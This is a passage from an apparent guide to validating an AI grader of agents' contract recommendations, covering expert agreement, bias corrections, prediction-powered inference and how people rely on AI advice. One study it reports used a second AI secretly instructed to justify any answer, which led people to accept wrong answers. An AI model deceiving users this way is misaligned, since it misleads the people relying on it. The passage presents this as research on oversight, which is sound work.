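To guard against convenient choices later, Gumus set aside 52 answers before any physician had seen them and recorded digital fingerprints that would reveal any alteration. He also fixed the analysis in advance, including the rule for choosing the main grading model. The physicians' grades are not yet available. The contract company could similarly fix its sample and pass mark before the experts begin grading.

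When the experts disagree, they can discuss the case or ask a third expert to decide. The 26 recommendations where the grader disagreed with the experts are also worth rechecking, because the experts may be wrong. If they had wrongly rejected 6 acceptable recommendations, the grader would probably have passed about 5 of them, and those would account for 5 of its 12 false passes. But rechecking only the disagreements can raise the grader's measured agreement with the experts and never lower it. The third expert should therefore receive those 26 mixed with a random selection of the other 174, without knowing which are which.

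### How much experts disagree

How much experts agree with each other shows how much agreement we can reasonably expect from a grader. In medicine and law, experts disagree a lot.

| Work assessed | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to health questions (HealthBench) | 186 physicians, usually two per verdict | Split on 22.5% of verdicts |
| Answers to health questions, Japanese rubrics | Two physicians per verdict, 911 verdicts | 75.6% agreement, kappa 0.51 |
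| German legal case solutions | Three blind reviewers per solution, 45 solutions | Highest and lowest scores 23.9 points apart out of 100, on average |

The first row comes from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians. Only 2.4 per cent of the variation in the verdicts came from some physicians being stricter than others, so replacing the strictest would hardly have reduced it. The physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. This pattern is partly built in, because the researchers measured answer quality from the same verdicts, but a weaker version remained after they corrected for the overlap.

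When a question was ambiguous or left out relevant context, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for questions without uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. For contracts, the first finding is a reason to give both experts every annex and the full purchasing rules before concluding that a case is a matter of opinion. However, missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

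On the same HealthBench data, a model can match physicians about as well as they match each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) uses macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a grader's performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the physicians, who scored 0.672 against their colleagues. This is a good result for a cheap grader, but the standard is low, because a model that does as well as a second physician will still often contradict the first.

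The contract company can make the same comparison. If its two experts reach a kappa of 0.70 with each other, the grader's 0.69 is about as good as a second expert's, but if they reach 0.90, the grader is clearly worse. For this purpose, the company should compare the grader with each expert separately, not with the final verdicts the experts agreed on. Those verdicts are steadier than one person's, and each expert helped to shape them, so it would be unfair to compare the grader's agreement with them to the experts' agreement with each other.

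Nagl and colleagues used a stricter test of whether a model can replace a reviewer. It sets aside one reviewer at a time and checks whether the model or that reviewer comes closer to the others' scores, with a small allowance for the model. GPT-5.4-mini did at least as well as three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, but it didn't match any reviewer on AI-written solutions. With so few solutions per reviewer, the test could easily have failed a model that was good enough, so this is weak evidence against the model. Still, it gives no support for replacing a reviewer on AI-written solutions, which are what an independent grader sees.

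### Two encouraging validations

Some published graders agree with people far better than this. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, examined 153 data-analysis tasks whose answers were single numbers. An agent system called LAMBDA had answered 72 of them correctly. A grader that used GPT-4o-mini accepted 70 of the 72 correct answers and none of the 81 wrong ones. Because the sample included only 81 wrong answers, the grader's actual false-pass rate could still be nearly 4 per cent.

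Zheng and Hsu also traced the source of grading errors. A simple program that took the last number in the output as the answer recognised only 26 per cent of the correct answers. It recognised 86 per cent when it used a better method to locate the answer and compared it in the same way. In one case, the agent correctly reported a probability of 0.61, but the program took the 2 from an instruction to round to 2 decimal places.

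The model grader also relied on the software asking the agent to state a single number when no clear answer appeared. Without this request, the model grader would have recognised only 35 per cent of the correct answers. An independent grader can't send such requests to the agents, so the user's original request has to specify the format. The contract company should also check whether any of the 14 wrongful fails occurred because the grader overlooked a sentence.

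The result is weak evidence of how well a grader can judge a contract recommendation, which has no correct number to match. One person supplied all the human labels and could see the automated grades during the first stage of the review. The agent and the grader also used models from the same developer, which may have made the grader more likely to share the agent's misreadings.

In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) validated a grader that scores each step of an agent's work on whether it serves the goal, avoids waste, uses the available information and checks the results. Three experts scored 50 steps using the same detailed rubrics as the grader, Claude Opus 4.8. The grader's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.912, with a kappa of 0.851, compared with 0.874 among the experts themselves.

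This suggests that a strong model can apply concrete descriptions of good and bad work about as consistently as trained people. The experts had first practised together on five steps, which probably raised their agreement. The 200 pairs of scores come from only 50 steps, so they provide less evidence than 200 independent pairs would. The comparison also favours the grader a little, because the average of three experts' scores is steadier than any one expert's scores.

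Wu and colleagues also had four models grade the same work, and the models' scores correlated at 0.81 on average. The researchers conclude that the scores depend more on the rubrics than on the choice of model. That is plausible, but models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. None of these figures measures how often the grader would accept a finished solution that an expert would reject.

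### Changing the answer to see whether the verdict changes

A grader could agree with experts partly by learning which criteria AI systems usually meet. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how large this effect could be. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, grade answers to HealthBench questions, then trained a classifier to predict its verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the question or the answer. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

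Even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criterion alone. If the contract agents almost always give the notice date and often miss liability terms, anyone could guess many of the verdicts without reading a recommendation. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained 15.8 per cent of the variation in the physicians' verdicts too. Predictability is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that the grader ignored the answers.

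Bagaria and colleagues therefore also changed the answers. For each of 493 pairs of questions and criteria, another small model wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The grader should have credited the first and rejected the second. The last column shows the results expected from tossing a coin for each verdict.

| Grader's verdicts on the pair | Share of pairs | Coin toss |
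|---|---|---|
| Both right | 37.7% | 25% |
| Same verdict on both answers | 44.4% | 50% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% | 25% |

The grader credited about 59 per cent of the answers meant to meet the criterion and rejected about 60 per cent of those meant to violate it, which is not much better than chance. The writing model may have failed to write some of the answers as intended, although the team inspected them.

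In a second experiment, the team kept the answers and reversed the criteria. The verdict changed as it should have in 16.8 per cent of cases for one set of answers and 32.2 per cent for another. Most of the unchanged verdicts were "unmet" both times. Some of these verdicts could be correct, because an answer can meet neither a criterion nor its opposite. For example, an answer that recommends renegotiating meets neither "advises the manager to sign" nor "advises the manager to refuse".

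The failure rates probably don't apply to a current grader. Qwen2.5-7B is an old and very small model, and the best models tested on RuVerBench had balanced accuracies of around 90 per cent or more. The tests are still worth copying because they are cheap and don't require experts to assess hundreds of new cases.

An expert could test the contract grader by taking 50 recommendations that correctly name a liability term and deleting that statement from a copy of each. The grader should credit the originals and reject the copies. If its errors were independent and occurred at the rates in the calibration set, it would get both verdicts right in 0.90 × 0.80 = 72 per cent of pairs. A result near 72 per cent would therefore be consistent with the grader's known errors, while one near 25 per cent would mean that the verdict hardly depends on the recommendation.

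The expert can also edit the contract instead of the recommendation. If clause 14 limited liability to twelve months' fees instead of one month's, the packaging contract would comply with that rule, and a recommendation that doesn't mention the clause would no longer fail for omitting it. A grader that still fails the recommendation may be reacting to the word "liability" without comparing the figures. These edited cases should stay out of the calibration set, because deliberate faults may be easier to notice than the agents' own.

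In an even simpler test, Gumus sent the grading model every criterion with an empty answer, expecting "not met" each time. In the first run, the model applied the penalty for refusing to answer in 14 of 30 cases, because it treated a blank answer as a refusal. Gumus changed the criterion to require an explicit refusal, and all 745 criteria then passed.

However, a blank page can meet some criteria, such as accuracy and restraint in the contract rubric. The company should therefore write down the correct verdict for every criterion before running the test. It should also repeat all three kinds of test whenever it changes the grading model, the instructions or the rubric.

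## From individual grades to a finding about the system

Sensitivity and specificity describe how the grader treats recommendations that experts have already judged. The manager has a grade but no expert verdict, and needs to know how likely the recommendation is to be acceptable.

### What one pass or fail means

In the calibration set, 126 of the grader's 138 passes (91 per cent) and 48 of its 62 fails (77 per cent) were correct.

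These percentages depend on the quality of the agents' work as well as on the grader. In the example of the improved agents, 5 per cent of recommendations were unacceptable and only about 30 per cent of fail grades were correct, even though the grader's error rates stayed the same. The table gives the counts for that case and two others.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | 5% unacceptable | 30% unacceptable | 50% unacceptable |
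|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, passed | 855 | 630 | 450 |
| Unacceptable, passed | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Acceptable, failed | 95 | 70 | 50 |
| Unacceptable, failed | 40 | 240 | 400 |
| Share of passes that are right | 99% | 91% | 82% |
| Share of fails that are right | 30% | 77% | 89% |

Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as a formula:

share of fails that are right = unacceptable share × specificity ÷ [unacceptable share × specificity + acceptable share × (1 − sensitivity)]

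If 5 per cent of recommendations are unacceptable, and the assessor fails 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the acceptable ones, the chance that a failed recommendation is unacceptable is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30 per cent. A fail still deserves attention, because that chance was only 5 per cent before grading. But a manager who discarded every failed recommendation would throw out more than two acceptable ones for every unacceptable one.

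The percentages are also averages over all kinds of contract. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that a judge's performance can vary across an evaluation set, and offers a version of its method that allows error rates to differ between groups. Suppose 60 of the 200 contracts have annexes, and the grader passes 32 of the 36 acceptable recommendations about them and 9 of the 24 unacceptable ones. A pass is then correct 78 per cent of the time for contracts with annexes and 97 per cent of the time for the rest. The manager should know the lower figure before signing a contract with annexes, though it is a rough estimate from a small group.

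### Correcting the pass rate

Now suppose the agents write 1,000 new recommendations and the grader passes 600. The company can't conclude that 60 per cent are acceptable, because the passes include some unacceptable recommendations and leave out some acceptable ones:

pass rate = acceptable share × sensitivity + unacceptable share × (1 − specificity)

This grader would pass about 41 per cent of the recommendations if 30 per cent were acceptable, and 86.5 per cent if 95 per cent were. The pass rate is too high for poor systems and too low for good ones, and grading more recommendations doesn't remove this bias. The two kinds of error cancel out only when two-thirds of the recommendations are acceptable. The calibration set happened to be close to that point, with 70 per cent acceptable.

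Solving the equation for the acceptable share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

acceptable share = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 57%

The grader passes about 514 of the 571 acceptable recommendations and about 86 of the 429 unacceptable ones, for a total of 600 passes. In this batch, a pass is right only 86 per cent of the time, so the manager should no longer rely on the 91 per cent from the calibration set.

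The correction assumes that the grader's error rates haven't changed. The pass rate may have fallen from 69 to 60 per cent because the agents got worse or because the new contracts are harder to grade, but the formula attributes the whole fall to the agents.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language models and give a formula for its uncertainty. For the contract company, it is

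variance = [0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000 + 0.43² × 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 60 + 0.57² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 140] ÷ 0.70²

The three terms in the brackets reflect chance variation in the new grades, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of sensitivity. The square root of the variance is 4.4 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 9 points either way. The acceptable share is therefore probably between 49 and 66 per cent.

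| Source of uncertainty | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 new grades | 26% |
| 60 unacceptable calibration cases | 52% |
| 140 acceptable calibration cases | 22% |

About three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Even if the company graded a million new recommendations, the margin would shrink only from 8.6 to 7.4 points. A report that gave the raw pass rate with its usual margin, 60 per cent plus or minus 3 points, would look far more precise than the evidence allows.

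The simple formula is less reliable with small samples, so Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval. It adds one right and one wrong verdict to each group of calibration cases, makes a similar adjustment to the new grades, and slightly shifts the centre. For the contract company, the adjusted interval is 48 to 65 per cent, almost the same as before. In simulations with a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the adjusted interval contained the true share about 95 per cent of the time. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true share.

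However, no formula can compensate for having almost no cases in a group. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes an audit of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. On film data, the estimate of specificity used only three cases, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The contract grader's corrected rate would also be negative if the grader passed fewer than 20 per cent of recommendations, and the company should then recheck the error rates before reporting anything.

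### How to spend the next 100 expert assessments

Since the 60 unacceptable cases contribute most to the uncertainty, the company gains most by adding to them. Lee and colleagues give an approximate rule for dividing calibration cases between the two groups:

unacceptable cases ÷ acceptable cases = (fail rate ÷ pass rate) × √(false-pass rate ÷ wrongful-fail rate) = (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × √(0.20 ÷ 0.10) = 0.94

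The rule is designed for graders with low error rates. The full variance formula gives an even split here, so the best 100 cases to add are 90 unacceptable ones and 10 acceptable ones, which brings each group to 150.

| Cases added to the calibration set | Margin, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 |
| 100 acceptable | 8.2 |
| 100 drawn at random from the new batch | 7.4 |
| 90 unacceptable, 10 acceptable | 7.0 |

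But the experts don't know which recommendations are unacceptable until they have read them. To find 90 in the new batch, they would have to read about 210. Picking mainly those that the grader failed would inflate its measured specificity. Reading a random 100 gives nearly the same margin with about half the reading, and also shows whether the old error rates still apply. If about 43 of the 100 are unacceptable, the grader should fail about 34 of them at the old specificity. If it fails only 25, the old specificity is probably too high for the new work.

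The company could also ignore the grader and use the experts' verdicts directly. If the experts read 200 recommendations from the new batch, the margin would be 6.9 points, narrower than the 8.6 points from 1,000 grades and the old calibration set. The correction saves expert time mainly because the company can reuse one calibration set for many batches, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

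Studies of real judges support this caution. Lee and colleagues tested seven models as judges against votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to work better than using the same number of human judgements to grade the answers directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

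In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even when they assumed unlimited free grading and an ideal split of the calibration cases, checking by a model reduced the number of human judgements needed in only 6 of 56 pairings on text questions, and in none on questions with images.

High accuracy did not always reduce the number of human judgements needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human judgements as checking answers directly. When most answers are correct, a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything. By the same measure, using the contract grader on the new batch would take only about 2 per cent fewer expert readings than direct assessment.

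### Prediction-powered inference

The correction uses the experts' verdicts only to learn the grader's error rates. If the experts read a random part of the new batch, their verdicts also give direct evidence of how good that batch is. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses this evidence by starting with the grader's pass rate on the recommendations the experts did not read, then adjusting it by the average difference between the experts' and the grader's verdicts on the sample that both assessed.

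Suppose the experts read a random 100 of the 1,000 new recommendations and accept 61, while the grader passes 64 of the same 100. The grader passes 536 of the other 900, or 59.6 per cent. Its pass rate on the sample was 3 points higher than the experts' acceptance rate, so PPI estimates the share that is acceptable as 59.6 − 3 = 56.6 per cent.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' result and uses the grader to correct for an unusually good or bad sample:

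estimate = experts' rate + weight × (grader's rate on the rest − grader's rate on the sample)

The weight depends on how closely the grader's verdicts track the experts'. With the contract grader's error rates, the weight is about 0.64, and the estimate is 61 + 0.64 × (59.6 − 64), or 58.2 per cent. If the grader's verdicts were unrelated to the experts', the weight would be close to zero and the estimate would stay close to the experts' 61 per cent.

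The next table gives the margin for each method if experts read a random part of the new batch and the grader grades all of it.

| Method | 100 expert readings | 200 expert readings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' verdicts alone | 9.7 | 6.9 |
| Correction, with error rates from the same readings | 10.7 | 8.4 |
| PPI | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| PPI++ | 7.2 | 5.3 |

With 100 new readings, PPI++ is slightly more precise than the correction with both the 200 old calibration cases and the 100 new ones. It also doesn't assume that the old error rates still hold. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than the correction in large samples whenever the calibration cases are a random sample of the same work and the judge is imperfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, no standard method is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight.

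The difference can be large with weak judges. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on a random tenth of the votes in each of three Chatbot Arena datasets, the 90 per cent intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with the correction. Their judges' sensitivity and specificity summed to only 1.14 to 1.46, compared with 1.70 for the contract grader, so the contract company would gain less from PPI++. With very few expert readings, the weight is also uncertain.

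Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the correction, because PPI fails if the calibration cases come from work of a different quality. The experts accepted 70 per cent of the 200 old recommendations and the grader passed 69 per cent, so PPI would raise the new pass rate by 1 point to 61 per cent, while the correction gives 57 per cent. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true share was 50 per cent in the new work and between 25 and 75 per cent in the calibration set. The correction stayed accurate throughout, but PPI became biased whenever the two shares differed.

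The two papers therefore recommend different methods for different situations. The contract company should use PPI++ when experts can read a random sample of the batch itself. When it has only an older calibration set, the correction is better, provided the grader's error rates have not changed.

### Testing against a limit

Sometimes the company only needs to know whether the agents are good enough. Suppose it will keep them only if less than 30 per cent of their work is unacceptable. At exactly 30 per cent, the grader would fail 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 31 per cent of it. But a fail rate just below 31 per cent could be due to chance, either in the new batch or in the measured error rates.

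*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lowers the threshold to allow for both. For 1,000 new recommendations and a 5 per cent risk of wrongly approving the agents, the threshold is 26.4 per cent, so the agents can be approved only if the grader fails at most 264 recommendations. The batch with 400 fails is far over that limit. The 5 per cent guarantee is approximate and becomes unreliable when the calibration set is extremely small.

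Feng and colleagues also warn against measuring a judge's error rates on the same data used to choose it. If the contract company tried several models on its 200 cases and chose the best one as its grader, it needs fresh cases to measure that grader's error rates, because that model's score on the original cases is partly luck.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose the company tests a new version of the agents and wants to reuse its calibration set. If the error rates are the same for both versions, the correction reduces to

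difference in acceptable share = difference in pass rate ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader passes 90 per cent of acceptable recommendations and catches 80 per cent of unacceptable ones, a 7-point rise in the pass rate means a 10-point improvement in the share that are acceptable. This correction can mislead if the new version writes so persuasively that the grader catches only 70 per cent of its unacceptable recommendations. Suppose 57 per cent of the old version's recommendations are acceptable, compared with 54 per cent of the new version's. The pass rate rises from about 60 per cent to 62.4, which the correction turns into an improvement of 3.4 points, although the new version is 3 points worse.

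*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such reversals with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions, and a judge read their reasoning without the final answers. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

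| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction, calibrated on Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, calibrated on each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

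In biology, the judge accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. The correction used error rates measured only on Qwen, so it attributed the extra rejections to wrong answers from Gemma. The judge was also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the correction divided the resulting error by a small number, which made it much larger. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

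In mathematics, the two models were practically equal, and the judge's performance showed no statistically clear difference between them. The shared calibration still produced a confident lead for Qwen. Neither of the judges in the study is among today's best, and the contract grader separates good from bad work better than either did. But even a good grader can have a small bias towards one version, and in a near-tie that may be enough to pick the wrong winner.

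The contract company should therefore run both versions on the same contracts and have experts read a random sample of each version's recommendations. PPI++ then takes no more expert time than a shared calibration set of the same total size. In Fiedler's study, PPI++ used as many labels as the correction calibrated on Qwen, split between the two models. With 200 readings for each version, the margin on the difference would be about 7.5 points if the two estimates were independent, and using the same contracts could narrow that margin. A measured lead of 3 points would still be too small to justify switching versions.

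Asking the grader to compare recommendations side by side doesn't solve the problem either. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a judge's comparisons alone can't show whether it prefers an answer for its quality or its presentation. An evaluator can test this with a few trusted human labels.

### Which solutions to grade

A model that costs cents per contract can grade every recommendation. If an expert does the grading, the company may have to choose which ones to grade. Grading those the manager doubts works well for finding individual mistakes, but it is a poor way to measure the system.

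Suppose 300 of 1,000 recommendations are unacceptable. The manager doubts 200, of which 100 are unacceptable. An expert who grades only the doubted ones will report that half the work is acceptable, when the true figure is 70 per cent. The expert will also miss the other 200 unacceptable recommendations, which are more dangerous because the manager trusts them. The correction for grading errors doesn't help, because the expert grades correctly and only the selection of recommendations is misleading.

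The company can still make use of the manager's doubts by sampling both groups at random and weighting the results by group size. If the expert finds 50 of 100 doubted recommendations acceptable and 75 of 100 trusted ones, then

acceptable share = 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 75% = 70%

Averaging the two groups without weighting them would give 62.5 per cent. The weighted estimate is sound even if the manager's doubts predict quality poorly, because the doubts only determine which group a recommendation belongs to.

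To make the overall estimate more precise, the assessor should usually read more cases from the larger group. Choi and colleagues grouped 8,000 of GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. The estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.6 points when the audits sampled every group equally, and by 2.5 points when they sampled in proportion to group size. The model had given most answers similar confidence, so the equal split put too many checks on small groups. In the contract example, a proportional sample would be 40 doubted and 160 trusted recommendations.

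The company should draw the sample before anyone sees the grades and count only the first grade for each request. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most PPI methods for evaluating AI assume that earlier results don't influence which cases people assess next. The ordinary margins of error therefore don't apply if an expert keeps grading until the results look good.

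Missing grades can distort the result in the same way. If the grader passes 580 of the 1,000 recommendations and answers "cannot tell" for 50, dropping those 50 gives a pass rate of 61 per cent. But the 50 are probably unusual contracts, and if the grader had complete files, the pass rate could be from 58 to 63 per cent. The company should report that range or have an expert assess the missing cases.

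## Reporting the grade and keeping the audit valid

The procurement manager decides on one contract at a time and won't study calibration tables first, so the report on each recommendation should start with whatever could change the decision and include enough evidence for the manager to check it. In the invented report below, on the packaging contract, the grader's copy lacks Annex B, which contains the price schedule.

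| Item | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Fail (first grade) | Both critical criteria unmet; score 35%, or 50% if the price criterion turns out to be met |
| Liability (critical) | Unmet | Clause 14: "The Supplier's liability shall not exceed one month's fees." Purchasing rule 6: "at least twelve months' fees." The recommendation doesn't mention clause 14 |
| Advice (critical) | Unmet | Recommendation, page 1: "We advise you to sign." Rule 6 requires renegotiation |
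| Price | Cannot tell | Annex B is missing |
| Exit | Met | Recommendation, page 2: "Give notice by 30 September 2029." Clause 21 sets the same date |
| Accuracy | Met | All 11 statements about the contract match the clauses they describe |
| Restraint | Met | The recommendation objects to no term that the rules allow |
| Grader's known errors | | Passed 12 of 60 recommendations that experts rejected; failed 14 of 140 that experts accepted; last check 1 December |
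| Record | | Rubric version, grading model, provider and date |

*OASIS* (Shakur, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that works in much the same way. A Texas medical centre has used it since 2023 to grade more than 7,000 recordings and pieces of written work. The platform stores a score, the evidence and a reason for each criterion, and the rubric, prompts and model name for each run. Every grade stays provisional until a person accepts or overrides it.

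### Why a bare score is worse

If the report gave only the score of 35 per cent, the manager would have to reread the contract or take the grader's word for it. Experiments suggest that people make better use of evidence than of a verdict.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people without help were right 69.3 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for those who saw only its search results and quotations from sources. No other format clearly improved on having no help.

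The quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose further, to 86 per cent, on the sentences it got right, but fell clearly on those it got wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score and no evidence also led people to adopt the fact-checker's mistakes.

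In a later round, when the participants had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. A report format that suits a new manager may therefore be wrong for one who has read hundreds of contracts.

The contract report has to include the verdict, because the manager uses a grader to avoid judging every clause. But it can show the quotations first, so that the manager reads clause 14 next to rule 6 and decides whether they conflict before opening the verdict.

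### What a second opinion does to people

The manager also has a recommendation from another AI system, which the participants in that experiment lacked. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) come closer to this situation in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They gave 162 people AI-generated answers about three science articles and made 30 per cent of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three relevant passages, and a third read an explanation from what the instructions called "a different AI" that would check the answer.

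| Participants saw | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | about 26% | about 9% | 45.8 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | about 19% | about 16% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | about 60% | about 2% | 25.4 |

The two middle columns are calculated from the group averages for acceptance and accuracy. People given the explanation accepted most of the wrong answers, yet they were as confident as the other groups. The second AI had hidden instructions to justify whatever answer it received, so the experiment is a good test of a checker that is independent in name only, but not of one that looks for faults.

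Second opinions that do disagree can lead people to reject right advice as well as wrong advice. In three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI model that was right 75 per cent of the time. In the first, with 428 people, some also saw another person's verdict on each review. They followed the AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more of its right advice, and their overall accuracy didn't clearly change.

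In that study's fitted model, for a typical person and review, a dissenting opinion from the people who usually agreed with the AI lowered the chance of following wrong advice from about 79 to 55 per cent, and the chance of following right advice from about 87 to 67 per cent. People became more suspicious in general, and only slightly better at telling good advice from bad.

A second experiment with 516 people found no clear difference between opinions labelled as human and those labelled as AI. In a third, 336 people could request a second opinion. Those who did followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI.

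The second opinions were weak, which may explain the lack of improvement. In one group they agreed with the AI on only 30 per cent of reviews, so at most 55 per cent of them can have been right. They also came without reasons. A contract grader that quotes the clause and whose fail grades are correct 77 per cent of the time should do better, but none of these experiments tested one.

Agreement between advisers can be more dangerous than disagreement. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AI models. The next table shows the results for the income task with three advisers when a person's first answer differed from the majority's.

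| | All three advisers agreed | One adviser dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Person was right and kept the answer | 21% | 60% |
| Person was wrong and switched to the right answer | 90% | 46% |

A single dissent made people far more willing to stand by their own judgement, whether it was right or wrong. Only 30 people did this version of the task, and the cases on which the advisers agreed may have differed in other ways. But a manager who thinks a clause looks odd could easily drop the objection once both the agents and the grader approve the contract.

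The same pressure can lead people to disregard a correct warning. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice. That figure rose to 64.5 per cent when one AI had confirmed a team's own wrong answer. A manager who already wants to sign, and whose agents agree, is in the same position as those teams.

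Showing people rival answers doesn't solve this either. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people a model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on questions where the model was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model's own 37.7. Most of the gain came from accepting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

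Results from legal work are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court files against a list of requirements with an AI assistant. They caught most of its mistakes but followed some, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. Checking one requirement at a time may have helped, as it would with the contract report.

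### When the grader fails a recommendation

Since people tend to overreact to some warnings and ignore others, the company should decide in advance what happens after a fail.

1. The manager compares the quotations with the contract and the recommendation. If the grader has overlooked a sentence or misread a rule, the manager may follow the recommendation and records why.
2. If the quotations are correct and a critical criterion is unmet, the manager doesn't act on the recommendation. For the packaging contract, this means renegotiating clause 14.
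3. If the manager still can't tell who is right, the cost of a mistake determines whether to accept the recommendation, refuse it or ask an expert.

For the third step, suppose an expert's reading costs $300 and always settles the question. In the calibration set, 77 per cent of fails were right and 23 per cent were wrong, so the expected costs are roughly

accept = 0.77 × loss from following bad advice

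refuse = 0.23 × loss from discarding good advice

The manager picks the cheapest of the three options. The amounts below are invented.

| Contract | Loss from bad advice | Loss from discarding good advice | Accept | Refuse | Expert | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order of printer paper | $100 | $600 | $77 | $135 | $300 | Accept |
| Office cleaning, many other suppliers | $5,000 | $400 | $3,871 | $90 | $300 | Refuse |
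| Three years of packaging | $80,000 | $10,000 | $61,935 | $2,258 | $300 | Expert |

The 77 per cent is only a starting point, because fails that survive the manager's check are probably right more often than that. The same reasoning applies to passes. About 9 per cent of them are wrong, so an expert's reading pays for itself whenever bad advice could cost more than about $3,450. Sending the contract back to the agents until it passes is not a valid fourth option, because each new try is another chance of a false pass.

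The manager who signs the contract is responsible for the decision. Other professions mostly take the same view of AI advice. Irons and colleagues mention policies, which followed cases of professional misconduct in the legal sector, that make users of AI tools responsible for the accuracy of the answers. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee family doctors in Germany, most participants said that doctors remain responsible for clinical decisions.

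This is fair only if the manager has time to check a fail and the authority to refuse a recommendation. The AI department is still responsible for the quality of its agents, and whoever runs the grader is responsible for the error rates in the report. For expensive contracts, the company could also require a second signature before anyone overrides a critical fail.

### How the error rates go out of date

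The error rates in the report describe how a particular grader performed on a particular kind of work at the time of the test. Each of the following changes can make those rates wrong.

| What changes | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agents get a new model or new instructions | Pass rate on new work moves, but verdicts on old reference cases don't | Experts assess a fresh random sample |
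| The grading model, its instructions or its software changes | Verdicts on reference cases move | Recalibrate before using new grades |
| New kinds of contract arrive | More "cannot tell" verdicts, longer files, unfamiliar suppliers | Experts assess the new kinds separately |
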